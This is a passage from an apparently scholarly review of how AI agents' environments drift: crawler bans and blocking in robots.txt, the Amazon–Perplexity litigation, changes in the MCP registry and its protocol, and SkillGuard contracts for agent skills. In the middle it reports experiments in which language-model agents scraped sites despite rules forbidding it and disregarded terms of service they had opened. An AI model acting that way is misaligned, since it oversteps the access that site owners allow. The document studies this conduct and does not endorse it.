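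More recent counts also depend heavily on which sites the researchers chose. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) examined sites from a list of the 10,000 most popular, while Mehri and colleagues sampled young software and finance companies, which want AI search engines to find them.

| Sites | Date | Sites with a ban in robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, Longpre and colleagues | 2024 | 3.4%, any listed organisation |
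| 2,000 sites with the most text, Longpre and colleagues | 2024 | 26.5%, any listed organisation |
| 1,895 popular sites, Imperial and colleagues | February 2026 | 31.8%, any AI crawler |
| Top 10,000 list, Chen, Chen and Karray | October 2026 | 13%, training crawlers |
| 569 start-ups, Mehri and colleagues | October 2026 | 3.2%, training crawlers |

These figures don't show a trend, because the sites and the definition of a ban differ. For the same reason, we can't use them to test the forecast by Longpre and colleagues that robots.txt would restrict another 2% to 4% of all text by April 2025. TechnologyChecker (2026), a company blog that uses data from the network company Cloudflare, reports that the main change in the year to September 2026 was an increase in explicit permissions for crawlers, not in bans. This is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that the rise of 2023 continued.

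### When the visitor acts for a user

Some companies use different names for the crawlers that collect training data and the agents that fetch pages at a user's request, so a site can disallow one and allow the other. OpenAI uses GPTBot for training and ChatGPT-User for users' requests, and Anthropic uses ClaudeBot and Claude-User. Chen, Chen and Karray found that 7% of sites disallowed the programs that fetch pages for users, about half the share that disallowed training crawlers. Among the start-ups, 0.9% disallowed fetching for users.

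It is unclear whether robots.txt should apply when an AI program fetches a page at a user's request. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* that such a program fetches the page for one person, as a browser does, but passes it to software instead of displaying it. OpenAI's documentation states that "robots.txt rules may not apply" because a person starts the visit, while Anthropic makes no exception for users' requests.

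Companies have also tried to exclude agents through their terms of service and lawsuits. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) lists Amazon, WhatsApp and the New York Times among those whose terms restrict automated access. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose browser has an AI assistant that shops in users' Amazon accounts. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon complained that the assistant did not identify itself and violated Amazon's terms.

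In March 2026 a court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity under anti-hacking law, but an appeals court vacated it on 4 August. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that, under the federal statute, the user, not the AI tool, "accesses" the site. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the appeals court left its ruling in place in September. The ruling concerns hacking, not breach of contract, and The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* (2026) suggests that companies may now rely more on their terms of service. A tracker that only compared versions of Amazon's terms would have missed these rulings.

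### What sites block

Chen, Chen and Karray measured refusals by fetching pages from 4,705 popular sites under different names at nearly the same moment. They kept everything else about the visits the same, so any consistent difference came from the name. Sites refused a visitor called ChatGPT-User 21% of the time, an unknown bot 5.7% and a Firefox browser 0.5%.

Few of these refusals matched a published rule. Of the sites that disallowed programs fetching for users, 62% served them anyway, and 88% of the refusals came from sites whose robots.txt did not disallow them. Out of 100 sites, this implies roughly the following:

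| | Site serves the visitor | Site refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt disallows it | 4 | 3 |
| robots.txt does not disallow it | 75 | 18 |

Of the sites whose robots.txt files disallow an agent, 38% actually refuse it (precision), and 12% of the sites that refuse an agent disallow it in robots.txt (recall). Operators therefore have to test whether an agent can reach a site.

The request for a page has to come from the agent itself, because many sites refused the researchers' visitor as a suspected impostor. It used the name of a well-known agent but did not connect from an address that the agent's company had published. When the researchers used Anthropic's real fetching program to request 180 pages that their imitation had failed to get, it received 77% of them. Agents from smaller companies, which may have no recognised address, probably face more refusals. Travel sites may also be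 stricter than most. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) found that 18.9% of 555 merchants' homepages were unreadable to automated visitors that identified themselves, compared with 43% of the 35 travel sites. Because there were so few travel sites, the 95% interval for their figure is wide, from 28% to 59%.

Blocks can also change on many sites at once. The network companies Cloudflare and Akamai carry traffic for 49% of the sites that Chen, Chen and Karray studied but account for 75% of the refusals. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) notes that more than 20% of the web sits behind Cloudflare, which set 15 September 2026 as the date to change the default terms that new websites present to machines. The following month, de Valois-Franklin and colleagues reported that one large network was blocking agents by default on new sites' pages that carry advertising.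 A fixed panel chosen before September would miss the effect of such a default because it would contain no new sites.

### What agents do

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, changed the robots.txt of a university site every two weeks and watched how bots responded. Average compliance was 62% with a request to wait 30 seconds between pages, 31% with a limit to one part of the site, and 26% with a near-total ban. The first figure is higher partly because many bots already waited that long between pages. TollBit reported that about 15% of identified page-fetching agents in Europe had reached forbidden addresses in the first half of 2026, according to PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026). TollBit sells bot monitoring, so it benefits from concern about such visits.

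To test models inside agents, Imperial and colleagues gave six, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, a tool for fetching pages and told them to scrape a site's landing page. On sites that forbid scraping, five of the six almost never refrained, and the sixth refrained 11% of the time. When given links to the rules, GPT-5.2 opened robots.txt every time and the terms 83% of the time, but complied in only 14% of cases. When models gave a reason for breaking the rules, it was usually that robots.txt allowed the visit, and they disregarded the terms. Pasting both documents into the instructions raised compliance above 70% for three of the models.

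A model can have a high compliance rate without understanding the rules. When told to ignore the rules, Claude refused to scrape 99.7% of the sites that forbid scraping and 98.5% of those that don't. Human participants without a legal prompt declined on 49% of the forbidding sites and 39% of the others, so they barely distinguished between the two groups. A test of compliance therefore needs both sites that permit the visit and sites that forbid it.

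Whether an agent checks robots.txt also depends on the software around the model. Claude almost always ignored the rules when it used the researchers' tool under the plain instruction, but Anthropic's own fetching program checks robots.txt automatically. Chen, Canini and colleagues confirmed this in autumn 2026 on websites they controlled, where the program had requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. OpenAI's program never requested the file. xAI's program identified itself as an ordinary browser and, as far as the researchers could tell, never requested the file either. The test sites' robots.txt files allowed every visitor, so the experiment didn't test whether the programs would obey a ban.

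OpenAI's program used to behave differently. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues noted that OpenAI's documentation treated opt-outs for GPTBot and ChatGPT-User the same way. In early 2025, when Kim and colleagues banned most bots from their site, they logged ChatGPT-User requesting only robots.txt. A site that banned ChatGPT-User in 2024 and never edited the file may therefore have kept it out at first but not in late 2026, and comparing versions of robots.txt would not detect the change.

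## The MCP registry: how fast agents' tools change

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that AI applications use to find and call outside tools. Programs called MCP servers offer the tools, and an official public registry lists tens of thousands of these servers. As with robots.txt, a listing can stay the same while the tools' behaviour changes. Three preprints from 2026 measured how the servers change, two by using the registry's entries and one by contacting the servers directly.

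### What the registry records

A server can run from a downloaded package on the user's computer or at a web address that the server's owner controls. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI application uses a server. The application sends a "tools/list" request, and the server returns its tool definitions, which give each tool's name, description and accepted inputs. The model reads the definitions and picks a tool, and the application then sends a "tools/call" request with the inputs.

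The registry is a catalogue of servers and doesn't store their code. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, an entry contains the server's name, where to find it, how to run it and a description. An airline's entry could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "com.example-air/fares",
  "description": "Search Example Air fares and seats.",
  "version": "1.4.0",
  "remotes": [
    { "type": "streamable-http", "url": "address of the server" }
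  ]
}
```

The entry contains no tool definitions. If the airline renames an input of its fare-search tool from "date" to "departure_date", the travel agent may fail while the entry stays the same.

Tool definitions can change a great deal. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,273 past versions of 515 servers from a public package store. Between the initial and latest versions, developers modified 32.5% of the initial tools and removed another 22.1%. These servers averaged 18 versions each, so they are probably updated more often than most. A tool's behaviour can also change without a new version. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly called 59 tools over eleven weeks while holding the servers' software at fixed versions, and seven began to respond differently.

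The registry keeps a history of its own entries. Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that an owner can't edit a published version and must publish changes under a new version number. Researchers can therefore read old entries without relying on a web archive. However, the registry is still in preview and, according to its documentation, the data may be reset, so researchers should keep copies.

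### A few servers make most of the changes

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, used 120 copies of the registry that a program had saved, up to six times a day, between 30 April and 28 July 2026. Over those 88.6 days, the registry grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers, and the copies include 19,099 different server names. For each server, Bharti computed one hash of the whole entry and another of the description alone, and counted a change whenever a hash differed from the previous one.

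Bharti had enough observations to follow 18,748 of the servers:

| Changes to the entry | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14,096 | 75.2% |
| 1 | 2,183 | 11.6% |
| 2 to 4 | 1,594 | 8.5% |
| 5 to 9 | 525 | 2.8% |
| 10 or more | 350 | 1.9% |

The 5% of servers that changed most accounted for 61% of the 15,805 changes, and the top 1% accounted for 27%. An average rate therefore describes very few servers. An operator whose agent uses 20 servers may see no changes for months, or one every few days because a single server changes often.

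The 75.2% is a censored figure because most of the servers joined after April. Bharti observed them for less than 89 days, and some of them will change later.

New servers change more often than old ones. Bharti followed 5,594 servers from their first week in the registry to their tenth, and their rate fell from 20.2 to 6.9 changes per 1,000 servers per day. The fall looks steeper, from 38.0 to 6.9, if all new servers are pooled. But many servers in the first-week figure arrived too late to have a tenth week, so the pooled comparison is partly between different servers.

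### Why compounding the daily rate fails

On a typical day, 1.47% of servers changed their entries (1.465% before further rounding). It is tempting to calculate from this how many will have changed after a month. If a share of 1 − 0.01465 stays the same each day, the share that has changed after 30 days should be

1 − (1 − 0.01465)^30 = 35.8%.

Bharti checked this by taking the servers present on a given date and counting how many changed at least once afterwards, which gives the cohort change share:

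| Period | Predicted from the daily rate | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 35.8% | 11.9% |
| 60 days | 58.7% | 16.3% |
| 89 days | 73.1% | 19.1% |

The prediction is three times too high at 30 days and almost four times too high at 89. The formula assumes that every server has the same chance of changing each day, whatever it did before. Suppose that one server in 100 changes every day and the other 99 never change. The daily rate is 1%, and the formula predicts that 26 servers will have changed after 30 days, but only one has.

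The registry is a milder case of the same pattern. At 1.47% a day, 100 servers produce about 44 changes in 30 days. If those changes fell on servers at random, they would affect about 36 servers. In Bharti's data only about 12 in 100 changed, because the same servers kept changing. New servers probably also explain some of the gap, because they raise the daily rate but are not in the cohort if they join after the 30 days begin.

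At the end of the study, 36.7% of entries had a latest version less than 30 days old. This is very close to the predicted 35.8%, but the match is misleading because the 36.7% includes servers that had just joined the registry and had never changed. The publication date in an entry belongs to its latest version, and Bharti's first attempt at the analysis failed because it treated that date as the server's own publication date.

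The measured 11.9% is an average over 60 starting dates, most of them only a day or two apart, so the 30-day periods overlap and share many changes. Treating them as 60 independent results would understate the uncertainty. The spread across three periods that don't overlap (11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3%) is a better guide to it. The 89-day figure is less reliable, because all nine of its periods overlap and start when the registry was small.

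### Which servers should be rechecked?

A few servers make most of the changes, so rechecking those servers most often seems sensible. Bharti tested this approach for scanners that read a server's description and judge whether it looks safe. Once the description changes, the scanner's verdict applies only to the old text. Bharti runs such a scanner, mcpindex.ai, as a commercial service.

The test ranked servers by how often they had changed in the first 44 days, then counted how many of the servers that changed later were in the top 5%. The top 5% included 26% of the known servers whose entries later changed in any way, about five times as many as a random 5% would, but only 19.3% of those whose descriptions changed. Ranking by the first 60 days raised these shares to 29.4% and 21.5%.

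Past changes do help to predict future ones. Of the servers that had changed their description in the first half of the study, 13.8% did so again in the second half, compared with 2.8% of the others. But very few servers had any such history. Take 1,000 servers, of which 50 have changed their description before, roughly the proportion Bharti found:

- Of the 50 with an earlier change, 13.8% change again, which is about 7 servers.
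- Of the 950 without one, 2.8% change, which is about 27 servers.

Rechecking all 50 finds 7 of the 34 servers that change, or about 20%. The other 27 are among the remaining servers, which are individually unlikely to change but 19 times as numerous. A larger budget doesn't improve the ranking, because every remaining server has a score of zero and their order doesn't indicate which are more likely to change.

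These figures cover only servers that existed when Bharti made the ranking. Between 43% and 51% of the servers that later changed their entries joined the registry after that, so no ranking based on past changes could have included them. The top 5% of the ranking contained only 9% to 12% of all the servers that changed their descriptions, including new ones.

Bharti instead recommends comparing each description's current hash with the hash of the version the scanner judged, and rechecking the description whenever they differ. In the last 30 days of the study, this would have required about 39 rechecks a day. Bharti also recommends a regular sweep of the whole registry, which takes about 2,700 checks a day if done weekly or 630 if monthly. Bharti's scanner now works in much the same way, so Bharti has a commercial interest in the recommendation. But Bharti released the data and code behind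 the ranking test, so other researchers can repeat it.

The first version of the preprint estimated about 20 rechecks a day because it treated the share of servers in a cohort that changed as the rate of changes. Over 30 days, 3.3% of the 18,966 servers changed their description at least once, which is about 21 servers a day. This leaves out repeat changes and all changes by servers that joined during the month. A team staffed from that figure would have had about half the people it needed.

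A scanner's verdict can also be out of date when it is issued. Bharti found that 747 of the scanner's 18,543 current verdicts applied to descriptions that the registry no longer published. For 379 of them, the description had already changed when the scanner issued the verdict, because the scanner was reading an old copy of the registry. Bharti has not released these records, so nobody else can check the counts.

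An operator whose agents use 20 servers doesn't need ranking, because a program can compare all 20 entries at every visit. The registry's 100-character limit on descriptions is a harder problem, because even a perfect record of changes to those descriptions would miss most of the text that a model reads when it chooses a tool.

### Half of the servers, or a fifth?

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, downloaded the registry once, in August 2026, and used its version histories to look back as far as September 2025. The download contained 21,643 servers and 72,606 versions, but no tool definitions. Kraishan compared each version with the next and looked for changes in the description, the software packages or the remote endpoint (the web address where an application reaches the server).

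Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 4,547 had changed at least one of these, or 51.1%. This seems to contradict Bharti's finding that three-quarters of servers never changed. But the two shares have different denominators:

| What is counted | Servers | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan: changed, among servers with several versions | 4,547 | 8,900 | 51.1% |
| Kraishan: changed, among all servers | 4,547 | 21,643 | 21.0% |
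| Kraishan: published more than one version | 8,900 | 21,643 | 41.1% |
| Bharti: changed any part of the entry | 4,652 | 18,748 | 24.8% |

The other 12,743 servers in Kraishan's data have only one version. Owners can't edit a published version, so these servers' entries cannot have changed. Leaving them out restricts the count to servers whose owners have published an update, and it is not surprising that half of those updates altered something. The 51.1% is useful for predicting what an update will contain, but the 21.0% is the right figure for an operator who wants to know how many listed servers have changed.

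Kraishan's 21.0% is lower than Bharti's 24.8%, even though Kraishan's version histories go back eleven months and Bharti's copies cover less than three. This is probably because Bharti counted a change in any part of the entry, including the version number, while Kraishan counted only three parts. If a new version number counts as a change, 41.1% of Kraishan's servers changed. The two studies are therefore compatible, but neither percentage means much without its definition of change, its denominator and its period.

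### Silent changes and moved endpoints

Kraishan found silent changes (same name, new meaning or destination) in 40.6% of the servers with several versions, or about 3,600 servers. But Kraishan counted every rewritten description as a silent change, so even a spelling correction would count. Descriptions were rewritten on 3,242 servers, so the share of servers whose listed meaning or destination really changed is probably well below 40.6%.

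Moved endpoints are more serious. Kraishan found 370 servers that had kept their name but moved their endpoint to a different host (a different machine name on the internet). An agent could send a customer's passport number to one company's computer in March and to another's in June, under the same server name. Kraishan believes most of these moves are routine, such as a change of hosting company, but the registry cannot distinguish a routine move from a takeover. It checks that a publisher owns the server's name, but according to Model Context Protocol's guide to remote servers, it does not check who controls the web address.

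Users may not notice such a move either. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications that use MCP and found that only 37.2% require a person's approval before a tool runs.

The 370 servers are 4.2% of those with several versions and 1.7% of all servers. Both figures understate the risk for agents that use remote servers, because they also count servers that run only on the user's own computer and have no endpoint to move. About 36% of the version records list a remote endpoint. If the same share holds for servers with several versions, about 12% of those with a remote endpoint moved it.

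Kraishan also found that among servers that changed, the median time from first publication to first change was zero days. This fits Bharti's finding that new servers change most. Kraishan concludes that a typical server of this kind has already changed by the time a user has reviewed it. That holds only for users who install a server on the day it appears, because a user who installs it three months later reviews a version published after those early changes.

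Kraishan also scanned the servers' source code for security weaknesses. Servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a serious finding (95% interval 2.56 to 3.42). The odds are the number of servers with a finding divided by the number without one. For example, if 10 of 100 servers without silent changes had a finding, their odds would be 10 to 90. The odds for servers with silent changes would then be 29.6 to 90, which means about 25 in 100 would have a finding, or two and a half times the risk.

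This is a correlation, and Kraishan doesn't claim that silent changes make servers less secure. Careless developers may both rewrite their entries often and write weaker code. Age and size could also contribute, and the odds ratio of 2.96 doesn't adjust for either. Older servers have had more time to change, and Kraishan found more weaknesses in older servers and in those with more code. In addition, only 56% of the scanner's findings were real in a hand-checked sample with equal numbers from each class of weakness. Silent changes could still be an easy way to choose which servers to inspect sooner, as long as nobody treats a server without them as safe.

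### A thousand live servers, probed twice

The registry's entries can't show whether a server still responds or which version of the protocol it supports. On 28 July 2026, MCP changed how applications connect to servers. Previously, an application opened each connection with an "initialize" request, in which it and the server agreed on a version. Under the new method, described in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), every request includes the protocol version, and an application can send "server/discover" to find out what a server supports. An application that uses only the new method can't connect to a server that supports only the old one.

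In *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly servers adopted the new method. They drew 1,000 registry entries at random from the 31,326 that had a suitable remote endpoint. On 24 October and again on 24 November, they sent each of the same 1,000 endpoints one "initialize" request and one "server/discover" request, without logging in.

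In the table, each row shows where a group of servers stood in October, and the columns show where the same servers stood in November:

| October ↓ / November → | October total | Old only | Both | New only | Login required | Unreachable | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old only | 499 | 395 | 27 | 0 | 6 | 62 | 9 |
| Both | 98 | 0 | 91 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| New only | 29 | 0 | 1 | 26 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
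| Login required | 292 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 266 | 14 | 6 |
| Unreachable | 40 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 34 | 3 |
| Other | 42 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 38 |
| November total | 1,000 | 400 | 123 | 26 | 275 | 119 | 57 |

In October, 626 servers revealed which method they supported, and 499 of them (79.7%) supported only the old one. In November, 549 revealed it, and 400 of those (72.9%) supported only the old one. The two percentages describe different groups of servers, because 86 servers stopped revealing their method between the two dates and 9 started. The drop of almost 7 percentage points therefore may not reflect steady adoption of the new method.

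Among the 540 servers whose method the researchers could observe on both dates, the share that supported only the old method fell 5 points, from 78.1% to 73.1%. The rest of the apparent fall, almost 2 points, came from changes in which servers the researchers could observe. Servers that supported only the old method were more likely to be unobservable on the second date (77 of 499, or 15%) than those that supported the new one (9 of 127, or 7%).

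One host caused much of this. It accounted for 47 of the failed connections in November, and 46 of those 47 servers had supported only the old method in October. If the host were repaired and all 46 came back unchanged, the share of servers supporting only the old method would rise from 72.9% to 75.0%, which could be mistaken for servers abandoning the new method.

Keeping all 1,000 servers in the denominator avoids this error. The number known to support the new method rose from 127 to 149, or from 12.7% to 14.9%. This count misses servers that support the new method but were behind a login or offline that day.

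Comparing different surveys is riskier still. Wang and colleagues found the new method on 127 of 626 servers (20%) in October, and they cite an earlier preprint by Sunkavalli that found it on 3 of 188 (2%) in late August. The surveys used different sampling frames and checks, and Wang and colleagues warn against comparing the shares directly. Much of the apparent rise could also come from new servers that supported the method from the start. Of the 991 servers in the panel whose history Wang and colleagues could retrieve, 581 first appeared in the registry after the earlier survey.

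### Sixteen servers under one domain

Of the 422 servers that supported only the old method in October and whose method was still visible in November, 27 (6.4%) had added the new one. The 95% interval would be 4.4% to 9.1% if the servers were independent, but 16 of the 27 were under one internet domain, and all 16 made the same switch. They probably have one owner who updated them together, so they should count as closer to one decision than to 16 separate ones. The other 11 were each under a different domain.

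To allow for this, Wang and colleagues sorted the panel into 685 groups by domain and used a method called the cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw 685 groups at random from the 685, putting each one back after drawing it. Some groups will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate the share of servers that switched in the groups drawn.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

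About 37% of such draws leave out the domain with 16 switches. Without it, and with the rest of the panel unchanged, 11 of 406 servers switched, or 2.7%. Other draws include the domain twice, which raises the share to 43 of 438, or 9.8%. The resulting interval runs from 1.6% to 16.4%, about three times as wide as the one that treats servers as independent. The rise from 12.7% to 14.9% also becomes uncertain, because its interval now runs from a fall of 0.1 points to a rise of 6.1 points.

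A domain is only a rough guide to ownership. The 110 servers on one hosting platform's domain form a single group, although they may have many owners, and one owner may use several domains. Wang and colleagues added this analysis after seeing the November results, so they describe it as a check and report it alongside their original intervals.

The 16 servers under the large domain may already have supported the new method in October for users who logged in. That month, all 16 answered the old request but required a login for the new one. If so, the owner didn't switch them to the new method and only removed the login requirement. Excluding every server that had refused the new request in this way leaves 10 switches among 386 servers, or 2.6%. However, all 16 servers also reported a different software version in November, which is some evidence of a real update. Either way, the change matters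 to an agent that doesn't log in, because it could use the new method in November but not in October.

Adoption was slow by any of these estimates. In November, an application that used only the new method could not have connected to 400 of the 549 servers whose method was known. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that applications keep the old method as a fallback.

### Listed but gone

Servers disappear much faster than their registry entries do. By the end of Bharti's study, only 133 of the servers seen in the registry were missing from it. Many others vanished briefly and returned, nearly always with the same entry, which suggests faults in the copying or the registry rather than decisions by owners. By contrast, when Liu and colleagues tested remote servers from Smithery, a hosting platform, every week for three months, the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. *What a Random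 Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) cites an audit in which 41.6% of confirmed servers on the open internet disappeared within three days.

Wang and colleagues checked the registry entries for the 86 servers that had stopped revealing their method. Three had moved to a new address and five were no longer listed. The other 78 had the same address as in October, so comparing their registry addresses would have shown no change.

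## Checking only the changes that matter: contracts for agent skills

An agent relies on only a few of the packages, pages and registry entries that change around it, so an operator alerted to every change would probably dismiss most of the alerts. A monitor can avoid many useless alerts by checking only what the agent's instructions depend on. For many agents, those instructions include skills, which are written procedures that the agent loads when a task needs them.

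A skill is typically a folder with a text file named SKILL.md, which gives the skill's name and description, followed by instructions. Jiang and colleagues distinguish a skill from a tool, which performs a single operation, and from a memory, which records what happened. They cite a benchmark in which curated skills raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points on average.

### How a skill goes out of date

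A skill for the travel agent could look like this:

```markdown
---
name: fare-report
description: Save Example Air fares as a table.
---
1. Install the fare client.
   # Last tested with farekit 2.3.1
   pip install farekit==2.3.1
2. Request fares from /v1/fares with the key in FARE_API_KEY.
3. Copy the "price" field into the table.

Background reading: the airline's developer blog
```

The line that begins with "pip install" pins the requirement, meaning it specifies exactly version 2.3.1 of a software package. The line above it is a comment for human readers.

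The skill will fail if farekit's developers withdraw that version, if the airline moves its fares to another address, or if it replaces keys with a different login method. The skill file won't change in any of these cases, so the agent will keep loading it. Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026), in *From Registry to Repository*, point out that a person may notice outdated instructions and work around them, while an agent acts on them. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026), a test of skills for software engineering, found that some skills lowered agents' success by up to 17 points because the agents followed the skills' templates instead of the task's explicit instructions.

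Many skills receive no maintenance. Gao and colleagues studied 2,462 skills that developers had copied from a public registry into their own projects, and 53% of the copies never changed afterwards. For 40% of those unchanged copies, the registry's version had since changed. In a sample of locally written skills that developers had edited, about 24% had edits for renamed files or substituted tools, mostly to keep up with the developers' own projects, and only 4% had edits for new releases of outside software. The 4% could mean that few outside releases mattered or that few developers noticed them, so counting edits to skills is a poor way to measure environmental drift.

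### From mentions to contracts

An environment contract is a checkable assumption about a dependency that must hold for the agent's procedure to work. Fan and colleagues built SkillGuard, a monitor that derives such contracts from a skill's text and tests only those. It works in five steps:

1. Find mentions of outside things. A program searches for 15 kinds of pattern, such as addresses, version numbers and names of settings. A language model then adds assumptions that patterns miss, such as the expectation that fares arrive in a field named "price".
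2. Decide the role of each mention. The model labels a mention operational if the skill relies on it to work, and incidental if a change to it would make no difference.
3. Turn each operational mention into a contract, which records the type of dependency, its value and the passage it came from.
4. Test the contracts against a list of known changes or, without such a list, against live sources such as package registries.
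5. If a contract fails, give a language model the skill, the failed contract and, where known, the new value, and ask for a repair.

For the fare skill, the second step should produce these labels:

| Mention | Role |
|---|---|
| "farekit 2.3.1" in the comment | Incidental |
| "farekit==2.3.1" in the install command | Operational |
| /v1/fares | Operational |
| FARE_API_KEY | Operational |
| The "price" field | Operational |
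| The developer blog | Incidental |

Suppose farekit's developers withdraw version 2.3.1 and replace it with 2.4.0. A monitor that checks every version number could raise two alarms, one for the install command and one for the comment. SkillGuard raises only the alarm for the install command. If the developers had released 2.4.0 and left 2.3.1 available, the skill would still work, because its install command specifies 2.3.1.

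The old value may appear in a different form in a list of known changes than in the skill, for example as "farekit 2.3.1" without the equals signs. SkillGuard therefore standardises both texts and accepts a match if one contains the other or if they share at least two meaningful words. One shared word is enough if the types of dependency are compatible. Such loose matching would normally cause false alarms, since the comment also contains "farekit 2.3.1", but SkillGuard discards the comment before it looks for matches.

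### How well it avoids false alarms

Fan and colleagues tested SkillGuard on DriftBench, their benchmark of 880 pairs, each of which combines a skill with a change or a control:

| Kind of pair | Number | Should the monitor raise an alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Drift generated by a language model | 174 | Yes |
| Real drift from package registries and changelogs | 107 | Yes |
| No change | 49 | No |
| Only the skill's formatting changed | 300 | No |
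| A value changed without affecting the procedure | 250 | No |

SkillGuard raised no false alarms in the 599 cases in the last three rows. But 349 of them contain no changed outside value, so they barely test whether SkillGuard can tell operational mentions from incidental ones. The 250 controls in the last row do test this, and for them alone the upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 1.5% instead of 0.6%, which is still very good.

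Fan and colleagues contrast it with probes that check outside values without contracts, which had a false-positive rate of 40%. The two figures can't come from the same cases. A 40% rate on 599 controls would mean about 240 false alarms. With the probes' reported precision of 60%, there would also have to be about 360 correct alarms, but the benchmark contains only 281 drifts. By the usual definitions, the probes' reported precision, recall and false-positive rate imply a test with fewer than 150 controls. Ignoring roles probably causes many more false alarms, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

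SkillGuard raised no false alarms, but its role labels are less accurate than that suggests. Measured against two people's labels for 200 mentions, 89.5% of the mentions it labelled operational were correct, and it identified 83.4% of the operational mentions. A comment wrongly labelled operational causes no alarm until its value changes, so most such errors have no visible effect. Wrongly labelling an operational mention incidental is worse, because SkillGuard will never check it.

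### The missed quarter

With the best of the five models tested, SkillGuard found 32 of 42 drifts, a recall of 76% (95% interval: 62% to 88%). It found all eight changes to web addresses and version numbers. The ten it missed were three changed settings, two deprecated features, two changed data formats, an API migration, a dependency update and a new login method. These types are harder to find because the skill's assumption often appears only in prose or in an example of the output. With the weakest model, recall was 24%, so changing the model inside the monitor could be mistaken for drift.

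The best result may also overstate how well the system works. It came from Qwen3.6-Plus, which also proposed the generated drifts, and a model may more easily recognise the kinds of changes it would propose itself. A second model and the researchers checked that the proposed changes were valid, but this doesn't remove any such advantage.

SkillGuard's pattern search, run without a language model, found 78% of the real drifts and 33% of the generated ones. The real drifts came from places such as the package registries PyPI and npm, where changes usually involve a name or number that a pattern can match. They cover five types of drift, while the generated ones cover eight. The real set therefore under-represents changes that nobody announces, such as a "price" field that starts to exclude tax. Neither set is a random sample of the changes that skills encounter, so recall measured on either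 may not hold for a particular operator.

### Live checks

A monitor in daily use has no list of old and new values. To test this situation, Fan and colleagues first recorded which of 49 real skills had drifted, then ran SkillGuard against live sources:

| | SkillGuard raised an alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Skill had drifted | 12 | 10 |
| Skill had not drifted | 2 | 25 |

Its precision was 86% (12/14) and its recall was 55% (12/22). With so few skills, the 95% Wilson intervals are wide, from 60% to 96% for precision and from 35% to 73% for recall. An operator can take an alarm seriously, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that a skill still works.

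The two false alarms concerned a documentation page that had moved and a broken link. On a second look, Fan and colleagues judged both to be genuine drift but kept the original count, so they call the 86% conservative. But they had earlier used a moved documentation page as an example of a change that may be harmless. Such a link is operational if the agent has to read the page to finish its task, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it does.

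The study also shows that 22 of the 49 skills (45%) had drifted. This can't be converted into a change rate without knowing how long each skill had been in use.

Live checking works only where there is a source to consult. Anyone can check a package registry to see whether farekit 2.3.1 is still available, but no public source shows whether the airline still accepts a customer's key or includes tax in "price". SkillGuard may miss changes to such contracts, so an operator should record these contracts as unchecked, not passed.

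Running the whole skill would test these assumptions too, but it requires a working environment and a way to recognise success. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao et al., 2026) found that only 35.2% of 84,200 public skills on GitHub include steps for verifying results. Some obstacles also appear only while the agent is working. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) tested learned web skills on altered sites and found that pop-up windows that blocked the agent's actions caused the most trouble. Repairing the stored procedure in advance cannot account for these pop-ups.

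### Does naming the broken contract help with repair?

Fan and colleagues asked a model to repair outdated skills and varied what they told it:

| Information or method | Successful repairs | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| "The skill is stale" | 2 of 20 (10%) | 1 |
| A plain description of the change | 12 of 20 (60%) | 1 |
| The failed contract | 25 of 32 (78%) | 1 |
| Repeated self-correction | 16 of 20 (80%) | 3 |

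The rise from 10% to 78% is large, but much of it probably comes from telling the model what had changed. A repair passed only if the required new value appeared in the skill and the old one was gone. A model told only that the skill is stale lacks that value, such as version 2.4.0 for farekit, so it will usually fail however well it edits. The plain description is a fairer comparison. It reached 60%, and the gap between that and 78% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Fan and colleagues therefore claim that contracts provide useful information for repair, not that they beat the other methods.

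The test can also reject good repairs. Suppose the model changes the install command to 2.4.0 and leaves the comment "Last tested with farekit 2.3.1" unchanged. The repair is correct and the comment is still true, but if the benchmark records the old value as "2.3.1", the repair fails because that number still appears in the file. A model that also changed the comment to 2.4.0 would pass, even though nobody had tested the skill with that version. In a separate comparison, a check that allowed for different ways of writing a requirement accepted 168 of 174 repairs, while the literal check accepted 165.

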